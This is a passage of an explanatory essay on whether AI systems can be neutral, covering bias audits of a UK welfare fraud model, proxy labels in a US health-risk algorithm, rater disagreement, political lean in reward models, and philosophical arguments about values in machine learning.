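# Can AI Be Neutral? Human Value Choices in AI Systems and the Problem of Who Audits the Auditor

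## What neutrality means and what a bias audit consists of

A bias audit tests whether a system departs from a chosen standard, and it ends in a verdict. Companies, regulators, researchers and campaign groups audit AI systems that rank job applicants, score welfare claims or answer questions about politics, and they sometimes give part of the work to another AI system. An older dispute about whether software can be neutral at all underlies the practice. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the US Congress in 2018 that the company delivers search results "in a neutral way", and Elon Musk wrote in 2022 that Twitter had to be politically neutral to deserve public trust. Critics such as the scholar Kate Crawford reply that AI is not neutral. The philosopher Phillips-Brown (2023) observed in *Algorithmic neutrality* that, despite this debate, nobody had studied the general notion of neutrality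 systematically.

A system used in Britain helps clarify these terms. People who claim Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to estimate the probability that a request is fraudulent. DWP trained the model on the outcomes of past requests, according to its public record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. According to the legal magazine Counsel, a request that scores above a threshold goes to a member of staff, who reviews the evidence and pays or refuses. That employee does not see the score or know whether the model flagged the request, because DWP mixes in other requests as a control group. The department made 1.4 million advances in 2024–25. DWP told Parliament that staff had rejected about 7,000 flagged requests over three years.

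### Neutral, accurate, unbiased, fair

Phillips-Brown defines neutrality by what a system is for. A search engine is for finding relevant pages and a copying machine is for copying, and each is neutral only if values outside that aim play no role in its results. Many copiers are designed to refuse to copy banknotes in order to prevent counterfeiting, so they are not neutral, though few people mind. The EU fined Google €2.42 billion after finding that the company had favoured its own shopping service over competitors in search results, which put a financial interest ahead of relevance. Google wants its search engine to make money, but that is the owner's goal and not part of the aim that defines a search engine.

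The welfare model's stated aim is to pick out requests with a high risk of fraud. If a minister who feared bad headlines had the department lower older claimants' scores, the model would stop being neutral relative to that aim, whatever the minister's reasons. But the definition takes the aim as given. A model could be neutral about finding fraud in benefit claims even if the decision to look there, and not in tax returns, favoured some people over others.

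Phillips-Brown thinks that global neutrality, meaning neutrality towards every outside value, is impossible for most systems that matter, because their aims leave some choices open. Local neutrality, where values of one kind play no role, is possible but weaker than it sounds. He imagines a search engine whose operators ignore politics entirely but give a lot of weight to how well known a subject is. Pages about a small, little-known party then rank lower. He argues that the party has a real complaint, since the operators could just as well have given fame less weight.

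Accuracy is simpler to define than neutrality, since it is just how often the results are right. A system can be inaccurate and still neutral. For example, a fraud model trained on sparse records may be wrong about half the requests it flags, even if no outside value influenced it.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in his book *Bias*, defines bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson, 2024) presents this account alongside a rival. A biased coin, for example, departs from the standard of a fair coin. A referee who makes random mistakes is bad at the job but not biased, because the mistakes aren't systematic. On this account, people with the same facts disagree about who is biased because they hold different norms. Each of them also tends to judge themselves unbiased, because they check themselves against the norm they already hold.

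A reasonable objection is that a systematic departure from a norm is not always a bias. A review of *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a basketball referee who always penalises the attacking player for collisions that are the defender's fault, and does so equally often for both teams. The referee systematically departs from the rules, but most people would call him incompetent rather than biased. An auditor can mostly avoid this difficulty by naming the norm, since the referee violates the norm of applying the rules correctly but not the norm of treating both teams alike.

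The rival account, which Johnson and the philosopher Louise Antony defend, treats bias as blameless in itself. On their view, a bias is whatever lets a system settle on one conclusion when the evidence fits several. Human vision, for example, relies on the assumption that light comes from above, and without some such assumption it could not turn a flat image on the retina into a scene with depth. *Comments on Kelly* (Berker 2025) disputes this use of the word and argues against positing a blameless sense of "bias". In either case, an auditor has to use the sense that involves violating a norm, because an audit checks a system against a standard, and a finding of bias has to state which norm the system violates.

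Fairness is the moral question of whether a system treats people as it ought to. Neither fairness nor neutrality implies the other. Phillips-Brown describes an employer who has two equally qualified applicants and chooses one because that applicant is from a disadvantaged group. The choice is not neutral, because a value other than qualification decided it, but it may well be fair. If it is, a system that could not take such things into account would be neutral but unfair. He concludes that neutrality is neither good nor bad in itself, and that the debate should be about which outside values play a part and what part they play.

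### Three questions about values

In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson separates three questions that the title combines. She starts with a 2018 Pew Research Center survey in which 40% of respondents thought computer programs could make decisions without human bias, while 58% thought the programs would always reflect it.

On one reading, the question is whether the whole process, including the data, is free of human values. Johnson thinks it obviously isn't, since real data reflect the society they come from. The welfare model, for example, learned from the outcomes of past requests, which officials produced.

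Neutrality might instead mean that, whatever the data contains, the engineers keep their own values out of the design. Engineers and analysts may be under pressure from a company that wants profit or a department that wants savings. Whether they manage this depends on the particular people and their jobs, so the answer could differ from one office to the next.

Johnson asks whether an algorithm could be free of values even in principle, if a superhuman engineer built it under no pressure and with nothing to gain. She argues that it could not, at least for algorithms that work on real data and affect real people, because evidence never singles out one conclusion and someone has to judge which mistakes are worse. Nobody in this debate denies that the decision to build a fraud model depends on values. The dispute is about whether the model itself can be free of them. The three questions also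 call for different remedies. Cleaner records would improve the data and better working conditions would help the engineers, but if Johnson is right, neither will produce a model without values in it.

### The parts of an audit

An audit is a documented process of gathering evidence and judging how far it meets the "audit criteria", according to the international auditing standard ISO 19011, which ANSI, the American standards institute, quotes in its guide for companies. Those criteria are the norm the audit applies. In practice, an audit of an AI system has six parts, and someone makes a decision at each. DWP's fairness assessment of the *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) shows all six.

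An auditor has to decide which parts of a system to examine. DWP officials looked at the model's scores, the staff who review flagged requests, and the delay to payments, which was typically one day for requests that staff went on to approve. An audit of the scores alone would have had no human safeguard to weigh against any bias it found. The head of DWP's Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service is accountable for the tool itself.

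DWP acknowledged that the traditional norm in equality analysis is that every group should be equally likely to have a given outcome, other things being equal. Its officials then adopted a different norm for this model. They compared how often the model flagged a group with how often staff confirmed those flags as fraud, and called the outcome "good" if the two figures moved in the same direction.

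That choice affected the audit's conclusions. The model flagged couples somewhat less often than single claimants, and staff confirmed the flags on couples only about a quarter as often. Because both figures were lower, DWP counted this as a good outcome. From the same figures, an auditor who required flags to be equally trustworthy for every group would have failed the model. That auditor would have passed it on nationality, where the model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals but staff confirmed the flags at nearly the same rate. DWP saw an inconsistency there and ordered retraining.

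**The test cases.** DWP's statisticians took the requests that the model scored between April 2024 and March 2025, one per claimant. British law protects nine characteristics, including race, sex and disability, but the statisticians could test only age. They would use answers to the department's equality questionnaire only if at least 70% of the relevant claimants had given one, and too few of the flagged claimants had. The 2025 audit therefore could not detect whether the model treated claimants of different races differently. The statisticians also tested nationality, living as a couple and reported illness, but warned that none of these could stand in for a protected characteristic. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that in an earlier analysis, in February 2024, the department listed disability, marital status and nationality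 as protected characteristics and found statistically significant disparities in every one it analysed.

**The measure.** The statisticians used a ratio that the Cabinet Office's Race Equality Unit had recommended to government departments in 2020:

$$\text{relative likelihood} = \frac{\text{share of the group with the outcome}}{\text{share of the comparison group with the outcome}}$$

A value of 1 means parity. DWP computed it once for being flagged and once for being flagged correctly, each time using the largest group as the comparison. Deciding whether a flag was correct requires a reference label, a judgment that the auditor treats as the truth. DWP used the reviewer's decision, so a flag counted as correct if the employee who handled the case refused payment. That employee therefore decided what counted as fraud in the audit. If staff were too quick to refuse payment to some group,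 the audit would record their mistakes as correct flags.

A bias audit involves two thresholds. The model's threshold determines which requests go to a person, and the auditor's determines how large a disparity has to be before it matters. DWP's analysts required statistical significance at the 95% level and then applied the "four-fifths rule", which they borrowed from other government statistics. Under this rule, a ratio is "notable" only if it falls outside the range 0.80 to 1.25. Couples' ratio for being flagged was 0.83, so it was not notable. With a range of 0.90 to 1.11, it would have been notable without any change to the model.

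DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination or unfair treatment and that it was reasonable to keep the model running, though it would retrain it. The department weighed the disparities against the human review, the short delays and the model's usefulness, which it put at about three times that of picking requests at random. Claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be flagged as those aged 35 to 44, and the flags on them proved correct little more than half as often. Senior officials had to judge how much fraud prevention would justify those disparities, because the statistics alone could not settle it.

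### Who does the auditing

Auditors differ in how close they are to the system. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself, as DWP did here. A second-party audit is done by someone with a stake in the relationship, such as a customer checking a supplier, or a firm hired by the system's owner. A third-party audit is done by an outsider. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) notes that insiders can see internal documents and data but their independence is open to question, while outsiders may have only public information. *Independent Evaluations*, from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, adds the concern that people who evaluate themselves may be more lenient. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) notes that organisations rarely share the results of internal audits externally, so DWP did better than most by publishing its ratios.

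Outsiders have also examined the welfare model, and they disagree. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, draws on DWP's internal documents and calls the model "riddled with algorithmic bias". The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain after Brexit, visited the department, saw classified material and closed its inquiry in August 2026 without further action. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) cites as a central reason that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model".

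That is compatible with the ratio of 2.27. A model that never receives a claimant's nationality may still use details of the claim that correlate with nationality, which Johnson calls the proxy problem. The IMA obtained an assurance of something like local neutrality, and Phillips-Brown's example of the small party shows how much room for complaint that leaves. The IMA also drew on DWP's own assessment and on reports by other public bodies, so it was only partly independent of the first-party audit.

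Some writers would not count the campaigners' work as an audit. When the auditor is external, *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) reserves the word for examinations with formal access to the system and a definite outcome, such as a pass or a fail, that other people can act on. This seems too narrow a definition of a bias audit, since a group without access can still choose a norm, measure the system against it and reach a verdict. Formal access does, however, change the evidence on which the verdict is based.

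All these auditors were people, and DWP's statisticians could count because the model produces a number and the reviewer answers yes or no. A chatbot produces text instead. Suppose DWP had a language model draft its letters to refused claimants, and an auditor wanted to know whether the letters to non-UK nationals were colder. Somebody would have to read them, and human readers are slow and expensive when there are tens of thousands of letters and a new batch after every model update. So the auditor gives the letters to a second language model, called an AI grader, with instructions that explain what coldness is and what separates a score of one from a score of five. The grader scores each letter, and the auditor averages the scores by group, compares the gap with a threshold and writes the verdict.

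The grader, however, has training data, a score and a cut-off, just like the system it examines, and it has a working definition of coldness where the welfare model has one of fraud. Somebody at DWP settled each of these for the welfare model, and people at a language-model developer and at the auditor settled them for the grader. A statistician with a spreadsheet is not much better placed, having also picked a norm, a set of groups and a range outside which a ratio counts as notable. If the welfare model needs an audit because of the choices inside it, the auditor needs one for the same reason, and so does whoever audits the auditor.

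## Data, labels and the choice of what to predict

The choices inside a system like DWP's start with its records. Nobody has a database of fraud, so the model learned from officials' past decisions. A label is the recorded value that a model learns to predict, and a proxy is a label that stands in for something nobody recorded. A developer has to choose what to predict, find a proxy for it, and decide whose cases to collect. If the labels are opinions, the developer also has to decide whom to ask and how to handle disagreement.

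### Medical spending as a proxy for medical need

American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex health problems dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so software ranks the patients. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used one. The researchers had access to the tool's inputs, scores and prediction target, and to the patients' later medical records. Outside researchers rarely get such access.

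The sample was 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, all at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically put patients above the 97th percentile forward for the programme. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who decided whether to enrol them.

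Obermeyer and colleagues checked whether Black and white patients with the same score $R$ had the same average outcome $Y$, a property called calibration:

$$E[Y \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[Y \mid R, \text{white}]$$

The equation roughly held when $Y$ was spending. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 a year and white patients $34,059. But it failed when $Y$ was health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, and at any given score Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia.

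The two results are consistent because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the sample was insured, so lack of insurance cannot explain the gap. The researchers point instead to transport, work and childcare, to distrust of the health system, and to the way doctors treat Black patients. A model that predicted spending perfectly would still have ranked Black patients too low for how ill they were.

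To see how much this mattered, the team simulated a fairer ranking. They swapped healthier white patients just above the cut-off for sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the group that qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The team then trained three new models in the same way, on different labels, and examined the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

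| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Any of these labels is defensible. The programme was partly meant to save money, and the Society of Actuaries judged ten such algorithms by how well they predicted cost. Avoidable costs, from emergency visits and hospital stays, suit a programme that works by preventing crises, and chronic conditions suit one for sick people. The models differ only modestly in how well they predict, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last. Someone has to decide what the programme is for before using the data to choose a label.

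Human review did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had drawn patients at random within each band of scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, which is not significantly different from the actual share. If it had picked the patients with the worst predicted health in each band, the figure would have been 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then changed only the label, to one that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

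### Whose cases and whose opinions

Insurance claims data cover only insured people and the care they received. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) treats missing people and distorted labels as separate faults. Police make more arrests in poorer neighbourhoods, for example, so arrest records are a skewed measure of crime however many people they cover. Medical records miss illnesses in patients whom doctors have underdiagnosed.

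The way people enter a data set can also hide a problem. *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand*, a paper on fairness measurement by Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders, describes a hypothetical company with a reputation for not hiring women, so only very strong female candidates apply. Worried about its image, the company accepts women and men at equal rates. A model trained on its records will learn to demand more of women, but an auditor who compares acceptance rates will find nothing wrong, because the model accepts both sexes equally often.

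Language adds a further difficulty because people have to judge whether a comment is hateful, and there is no later outcome to check their judgment against. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech data sets, found that more than half gave no information about who the raters were, and only three reported the raters' political leanings. Disagreements between raters were resolved by majority vote in 48 data sets, by extra raters in 27, and by meetings in eight. In nine, some of the disputed items were discarded.

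These rules can produce different labels from the same opinions. Suppose six people rate a comment's toxicity as 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 3, where 0 means harmless. The comment is harmless by majority vote, but toxic if the developer averages the scores and counts anything above zero as toxic. If the developer discards disputed items, the model never learns from the comment. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) used the same cut-off to turn graded ratings into yes-or-no labels, counting every score above zero as toxic or hateful.

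A developer's choice of rule matters more because part of the disagreement follows group lines rather than being random. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) tested several toxicity and hate-speech data sets and found that raters' ethnicity and gender were consistent sources of polarised ratings. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), perhaps unexpectedly, raters from outside the targeted group gave content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women higher toxicity scores than members of those groups did.

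Labels can also vary with raters' politics. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), crowd workers labelled social media posts about US elections. Conservatives tended to use the label "speculation" less often and "hate speech" more often. The association between ideology and the speculation label was moderate, at 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet raters agreed relatively well on that label. Raters can agree closely on labels that have a political tilt, especially if most of them have similar views, but developers often treat high agreement as a sign of sound labels.

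*Hope vs. Hate* (2025) tested whether such differences carry over into models. Its raters judged comments on LGBTQ+ news, and their politics affected their labels more than their sexual orientation did. The researchers then trained separate models on the labels from Republicans, Democrats and independents. The models agreed with each other more than the raters had, but the political differences remained.

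Whether merging the labels is a mistake depends on what they are for. If a platform has written a rule and wants raters to apply it, some disagreement is error and a single answer makes sense, although the platform made a value choice when it wrote the rule. If the aim is to record how people react, merging the labels discards some of the reactions the developer set out to collect.

### From ratings to a reward model

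Chatbot developers collect opinions on a larger scale. Raters see a prompt with two possible answers and pick the better one. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, a language model adapted to give any answer a score, and then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gives the standard formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model, for the probability that a rater prefers answer $y^1$ to answer $y^2$ on prompt $x$:

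$$P(y^1 \succ y^2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^1)}}{e^{r(x,y^1)} + e^{r(x,y^2)}}$$

Here $r$ is the score. If two answers have equal scores, the predicted split is 50–50, and if one scores a point higher, it is predicted to win about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula doesn't include who made each choice. The gap in scores would be one point whether the 27% who preferred the other answer were a random part of the pool or all the Republicans in it.

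Training can also exaggerate patterns in the ratings. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined surface features of answers, such as length. On average, these features correlated at 0.36 with the reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's, so the models had learned to reward features that people, if anything, slightly disliked.

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested whether removing opinion from the training data would remove a political lean. They first tested three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences, and all three gave higher average scores to left-leaning statements than to right-leaning ones. They then trained new reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They used three sizes of base model with each of four data sets, which included science questions,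 claims from Wikipedia and very obvious facts. They tested these models on 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics. Left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and data set, and larger models usually leaned further left.

The team looked in the data for an explanation of the lean. Political content made up about 2% of one data set and less than 1% of the others, and the team had removed what it found before training. They also used a simple model based only on short runs of words to check whether false statements and right-leaning statements happened to share a style. A shared style could explain the lean in one of the four data sets but not in the other three, and the team did not settle on a cause.

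The results by topic give little support to the objection that a model trained on truth ought to favour whichever side is right more often. In the truth-trained models, climate change added almost nothing to the general lean, though it is an obvious place to expect such an effect. The left's scoring advantage was largest on labour unions, and the right scored higher on taxation and the death penalty, where the disputes are largely about values. Still, an auditor who calls the gap a bias has to adopt the norm that both sides deserve equal scores.

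Elle later compared seven reward models with Americans' answers to 493 survey questions and found that the models best matched Southerners with less formal education. Both this study and the earlier one included a model called UltraRM, so the difference in results is not only due to testing different systems. The earlier study tested which of two partisan statements a model preferred, while Elle tested how closely a model matched a group's spread of answers across a whole survey. An auditor could therefore report that a model leans left or that it best matches Southerners, depending on which test they chose.

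Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that such leanings may come from the language model on which a reward model is built. That model has already learned from an enormous amount of text. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to versions of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest. The same developer had trained both reward models on the same human preferences.

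Christian and colleagues repeated this under controlled conditions, training pairs of reward models that differed only in the base model. The gap narrowed with training, but overcoming it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. With a third base model, Qwen, 100,000 were not enough. Anyone who picks a base model for its price or speed therefore also picks up some of its values. But the study measured preferences for words about relationships and achievement, not party politics, so it does not explain the left lean that Fulay and colleagues found.

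### Would more or better data solve this?

Developers can fix some of these faults, but not all, by collecting more data or collecting it more carefully. If a group is missing from the training data, an auditor can find this out by comparing the data with census figures, as Galdon Clavell and colleagues do, and the developer can then collect the missing cases. Wrong records can also be fixed, for instance by measuring with a better device. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* notes that the accuracy of pulse oximeters, the clips that measure blood oxygen through the skin, varies between racial groups.

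More data does not help in the same way when the label is a skewed proxy, and it can do harm. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) explain this in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* with the example of two people who have identical arrest records, one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. That person probably committed fewer offences, since it takes fewer to build up the same record there. If neighbourhood has little effect on crime, that person is also less likely to offend in future. But they are more likely to be arrested, so adding the address to a model trained on arrests makes it better at predicting arrests and worse at predicting crime.

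They prove a general version of this. Under fairly mild conditions, a developer should leave out an input if, with the other inputs held fixed, it is correlated with the proxy in one direction and with the real outcome in the other. If the proxy differs from the real outcome only by random noise, the usual advice that more information helps still holds. But developers usually cannot see the real outcome, so they have to make assumptions about how the proxy came about.

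Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also re-examined the health-spending case, using a synthetic version of the data that the original team had released. They trained one model to predict costs from all 150 inputs, and another from only the 128 that described current health. The second model identified more high-need patients at every programme size, and more of the patients it selected were Black.

The strongest version of the reply is that developers should choose the right label. Obermeyer and colleagues call label biases "fixable", and their 84% reduction in bias is good evidence for this. But the repair required a view of what medical need is. Counting chronic conditions gives each condition the same weight, which a doctor might well dispute. The hospital also assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most from the programme. If that is false, the hospital has to choose between helping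 the neediest and doing the most good. More patient records would help it estimate how much each person would benefit, but it would still have to decide which aim to pursue.

Disputed labels have the same limit. If a third of the public finds a comment hateful, a survey of ten thousand people can measure that share precisely, but the platform must still decide whether a third is enough to take the comment down. Developers can at least keep a record of the disagreement. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) catalogues data sets that include every rater's answer along with details such as age, ethnicity and politics, so a developer can see who would disagree with a decision before making it. In *Science and Values*, Ratti and Russo recount the philosopher Heather Douglas's broader argument that values affect how scientists characterise data.

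### The auditor's labels

Auditors get their test cases and reference labels in the same ways. Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out that common bias-testing tools, such as IBM's AI Fairness 360, start from a data set that already contains a "ground truth" label. If an auditor had given such a tool the hospital's spending figures as the label and tested for calibration, the algorithm would have passed. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) makes the general point that an algorithm can satisfy fairness criteria across groups while predicting the wrong quantity.

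*RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical AI before use, is designed to guard against this. It calls for a measure of need that a clinician could defend, that does not depend on the training label, and that comes from outside the model's own data. If the verdict changes when the auditor switches measures, the hospital should find an independent one. This would have caught the spending problem. Clinicians must still decide which measures are defensible, and they may disagree.

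Tests of reward models also give conflicting results. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) found that leading models avoided stereotypes about race and religion but preferred them for gender and occupation. These opposite tendencies added up to nearly zero, so an auditor who looked only at the total would have taken the models to be neutral. The model with the cleanest results on one data set also had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on another.

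Even the wording around a test item can determine the result. Ghazaryan and Dönmez gave the reward models pairs of actions, one morally acceptable and one not, and checked which action scored higher. With their standard prompt, one large model scored the acceptable action higher in 39% of pairs, which is below chance. With a prompt that included an instruction, it did so in 99.6%.

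## Why evidence and a stated aim leave choices open

Johnson argues that even an imagined superhuman engineer could not build a value-free model. If she is right, flawless records would not give DWP one either. Her argument starts from the fact that records of past requests never determine how to score a new request.

### Johnson's case against a value-free algorithm

Induction, or reasoning from known cases to new ones, always goes beyond the evidence. Imagine that every fraudulent request on record came from a claimant who had just opened a bank account. The records fit the rule that new accounts are a warning sign. They also fit the rule that new accounts were a warning sign until last April and mean nothing now. More records would eliminate some rules, but there would always be others that matched every past case and gave different predictions for the next one, a problem called underdetermination.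 Johnson uses Antony's term "Dragnet objectivity" for the belief that facts alone are enough. The term refers to a 1950s television detective who asked for just the facts. Johnson says nobody could reason from facts alone.

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume raised a harder problem when he asked what entitles anyone to think that past cases support a prediction at all. Replying that such predictions have worked before assumes that past cases do support predictions, which is the very point in question. Assuming that the future will resemble the past doesn't help the engineer much either, because any two requests are alike in some ways and different in others, and someone has to decide which similarities count. Johnson calls the assumptions needed to get from past cases to a prediction "canons" of inference. Andrews (2025) similarly argues in *The Immortal Science of ML* that machine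 learning cannot draw any conclusion without conceptual or theoretical assumptions.

Both sides of the debate about values accept this, but they disagree about which assumptions a scientist or an engineer may use. In 1977 the historian of science Thomas Kuhn listed five features of a good theory: accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Philosophers came to call these epistemic values, meaning values that help people find the truth, as opposed to social, ethical or political ones. According to the "value-free ideal", only epistemic values should influence whether someone accepts a conclusion. An engineer who chose the simpler of two models that fitted the records equally well would satisfy this ideal.

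Johnson objects that nobody can separate the two kinds of value cleanly. She builds on the work of the philosopher Helen Longino, who drew on feminist work on science to draw up a rival to Kuhn's list. Longino's list includes novelty, applicability to human needs, and a preference for theories that recognise many different kinds of things. Some of these conflict with Kuhn's values. Novelty, for instance, favours theories that depart from what scientists already accept, while Kuhn's value of consistency counts against them.

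Johnson finds two arguments here. The justification argument is about why anyone prefers one list to the other. A researcher who thinks that the accepted theories in a field have helped to keep women out of sight has a reason to want novelty, and a researcher who is content with those theories has a reason to want consistency. In both cases the reason is partly social. Similarly, an engineer might choose a model with a fixed, simple form over a more flexible one. If someone asks why simplicity should matter for this program, Johnson expects the answer to mention what the program is for and where people will use it. (She adds that each justification calls for another, which threatens a regress.)

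According to the constitutive argument, an epistemic value can carry social values even if nobody adopted it for social reasons. Johnson's example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which American regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. The trials had ignored average differences in how the two sexes metabolise the drug. Two decades later, research on driving found that women had been getting nearly twice as much as they should, and many still had enough in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving. One dose is simpler than two, but Johnson argues that this simplification seemed acceptable only because researchers took the male body as the standard.

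The Ambien example is weaker than it looks. One dose did not suit everyone, and a trial comparing men with women could have shown this. Simplicity can conceal a social assumption, but in this case a researcher who cared only about accuracy would have had good reason to run that trial. Norton (2021), in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, objects to calling such criteria "values" because the word suggests that people are free to choose them. Whether simplicity leads to the truth about a drug depends on the drug and on human bodies.

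Johnson's machine-learning example is more convincing. A loss function is the formula that assigns a penalty to each error a program makes during training. Engineers want these penalties to match the real harm that errors do, but no experiment can determine how much one harm matters compared with another.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Many of the standard examples in this debate come from medicine, social science and other areas with obvious political or practical stakes. Dotan, in *Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic Values*, points out that this lets opponents say that values enter only in such areas. She wanted an argument that applies to any subject and any reasoner, however capable. Dotan (2020), in *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, bases one on the no-free-lunch theorems, a family of mathematical results that the computer scientist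 David Wolpert first proved in the early 1990s.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) illustrate the idea with an example about oatmeal in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*. Someone eats oatmeal on three mornings and tries to predict each day, from the previous days alone, whether the oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N). There are eight possible sequences and 128 possible prediction rules. The table compares two of these rules. One predicts the same result as yesterday and the other predicts the opposite. Both predict "tasty" on the first day.

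| What happens | Errors with "same as yesterday" | Errors with "opposite of yesterday" |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |

Each of the 128 rules is right every day in one sequence, makes one error in three sequences, makes two errors in another three, and is wrong every day in the remaining one. This is because, whatever a rule predicts on a given day, half of the sequences still possible have the opposite outcome. If the eight sequences are equally likely, every rule is therefore wrong half the time on average.

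Wolpert proved something similar for programs that learn to classify things, and concluded that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". Engineers often use cross-validation, which means testing several methods on data held back from training and keeping the one that does best. According to Wolpert, they would have as much formal justification for keeping the one that does worst.

Dotan argues from this that if we assume nothing about the problem, accuracy gives us no reason to choose one theory over another. Simplicity and the other epistemic values don't give us one either, because the usual reason for trusting them is that they lead to accurate theories. The choice must therefore rest on something else, and she thinks non-epistemic values are the natural candidates.

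The problem is the assumption that all eight sequences are equally likely. Anyone who accepts it must think that, after any number of tasty breakfasts, the chance of another is still 50%. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote earlier critics who described this as a universe "in which learning is impossible". This is a strong assumption, and unsurprisingly no method of learning does well under it.

The result of assigning equal probabilities also depends on how someone describes the possibilities. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. If all lengths are equally likely, half of the cubes have sides of 1 cm or less. If all volumes up to 8 cubic centimetres are equally likely, only one in eight has sides that short. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that philosophers and statisticians have long abandoned the idea that equal probabilities are the objective way to express ignorance.

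Wolpert knew that some methods work better than others in practice, but he argued that people who use a method have to justify their belief that the world suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert's claim of equivalence needs a justification too, since it depends on the equal probabilities.

A weaker theorem holds without them. For any program that goes straight from data to conclusions, there is some situation in which it does badly and another program does well. In one textbook version, even if a program sees up to half of all possible cases, there is a situation in which its expected error rate is above a quarter while another program makes no errors. Every such program therefore has built-in assumptions that suit some situations and not others. Computer scientists call these assumptions the program's inductive bias, a term that doesn't imply unfairness. Dotan needs only this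 weaker result to start her argument, but the result doesn't imply that the assumptions have to be social or ethical.

### Assumptions that come from the subject

In *Values in machine learning*, Sterkenburg (2024) argued that underdetermination alone does not show that learning algorithms are value-laden. The December 2025 version still finds Johnson's and Dotan's arguments too quick, but now accepts that engineers cannot avoid non-epistemic choices in practice. The journal *AI and Ethics* published the paper in April 2026 (Sterkenburg 2026).

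Like Johnson, Sterkenburg sets aside the decision to build a system at all and asks what reasons engineers have for designing a learning algorithm in a particular way. He divides the algorithm into two parts, the model class and the learning rule. The model class is the set of candidate models, and it contains the inductive bias. The learning rule is the procedure for selecting one of those models based on the data.

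An engineer can choose a model class because it fits the subject. Sterkenburg adapts Norton's example of a chemist who finds that one sample of a salt has a particular crystal form and concludes that all samples do. The chemist relies on the principle that each crystalline substance has a single characteristic form. This principle goes beyond the data, but it is an assumption about crystals, and the chemist makes it in order to be right about them.

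One could ask what justifies the principle, and then what justifies that, until no answer is left. Sterkenburg accepts that if Hume was right, there is no ultimate justification for any such assumption. Social values cannot provide one either. If they could, they would solve Hume's problem, but someone's political commitments do not make the next sample any more likely to match the last.

For the learning rule, Sterkenburg has a mathematical argument. The most basic rule is called empirical risk minimization. It computes each candidate's error rate on the training data and picks the candidate with the lowest:

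$$\hat{L}(h) = \frac{\text{number of training cases that } h \text{ gets wrong}}{n}$$

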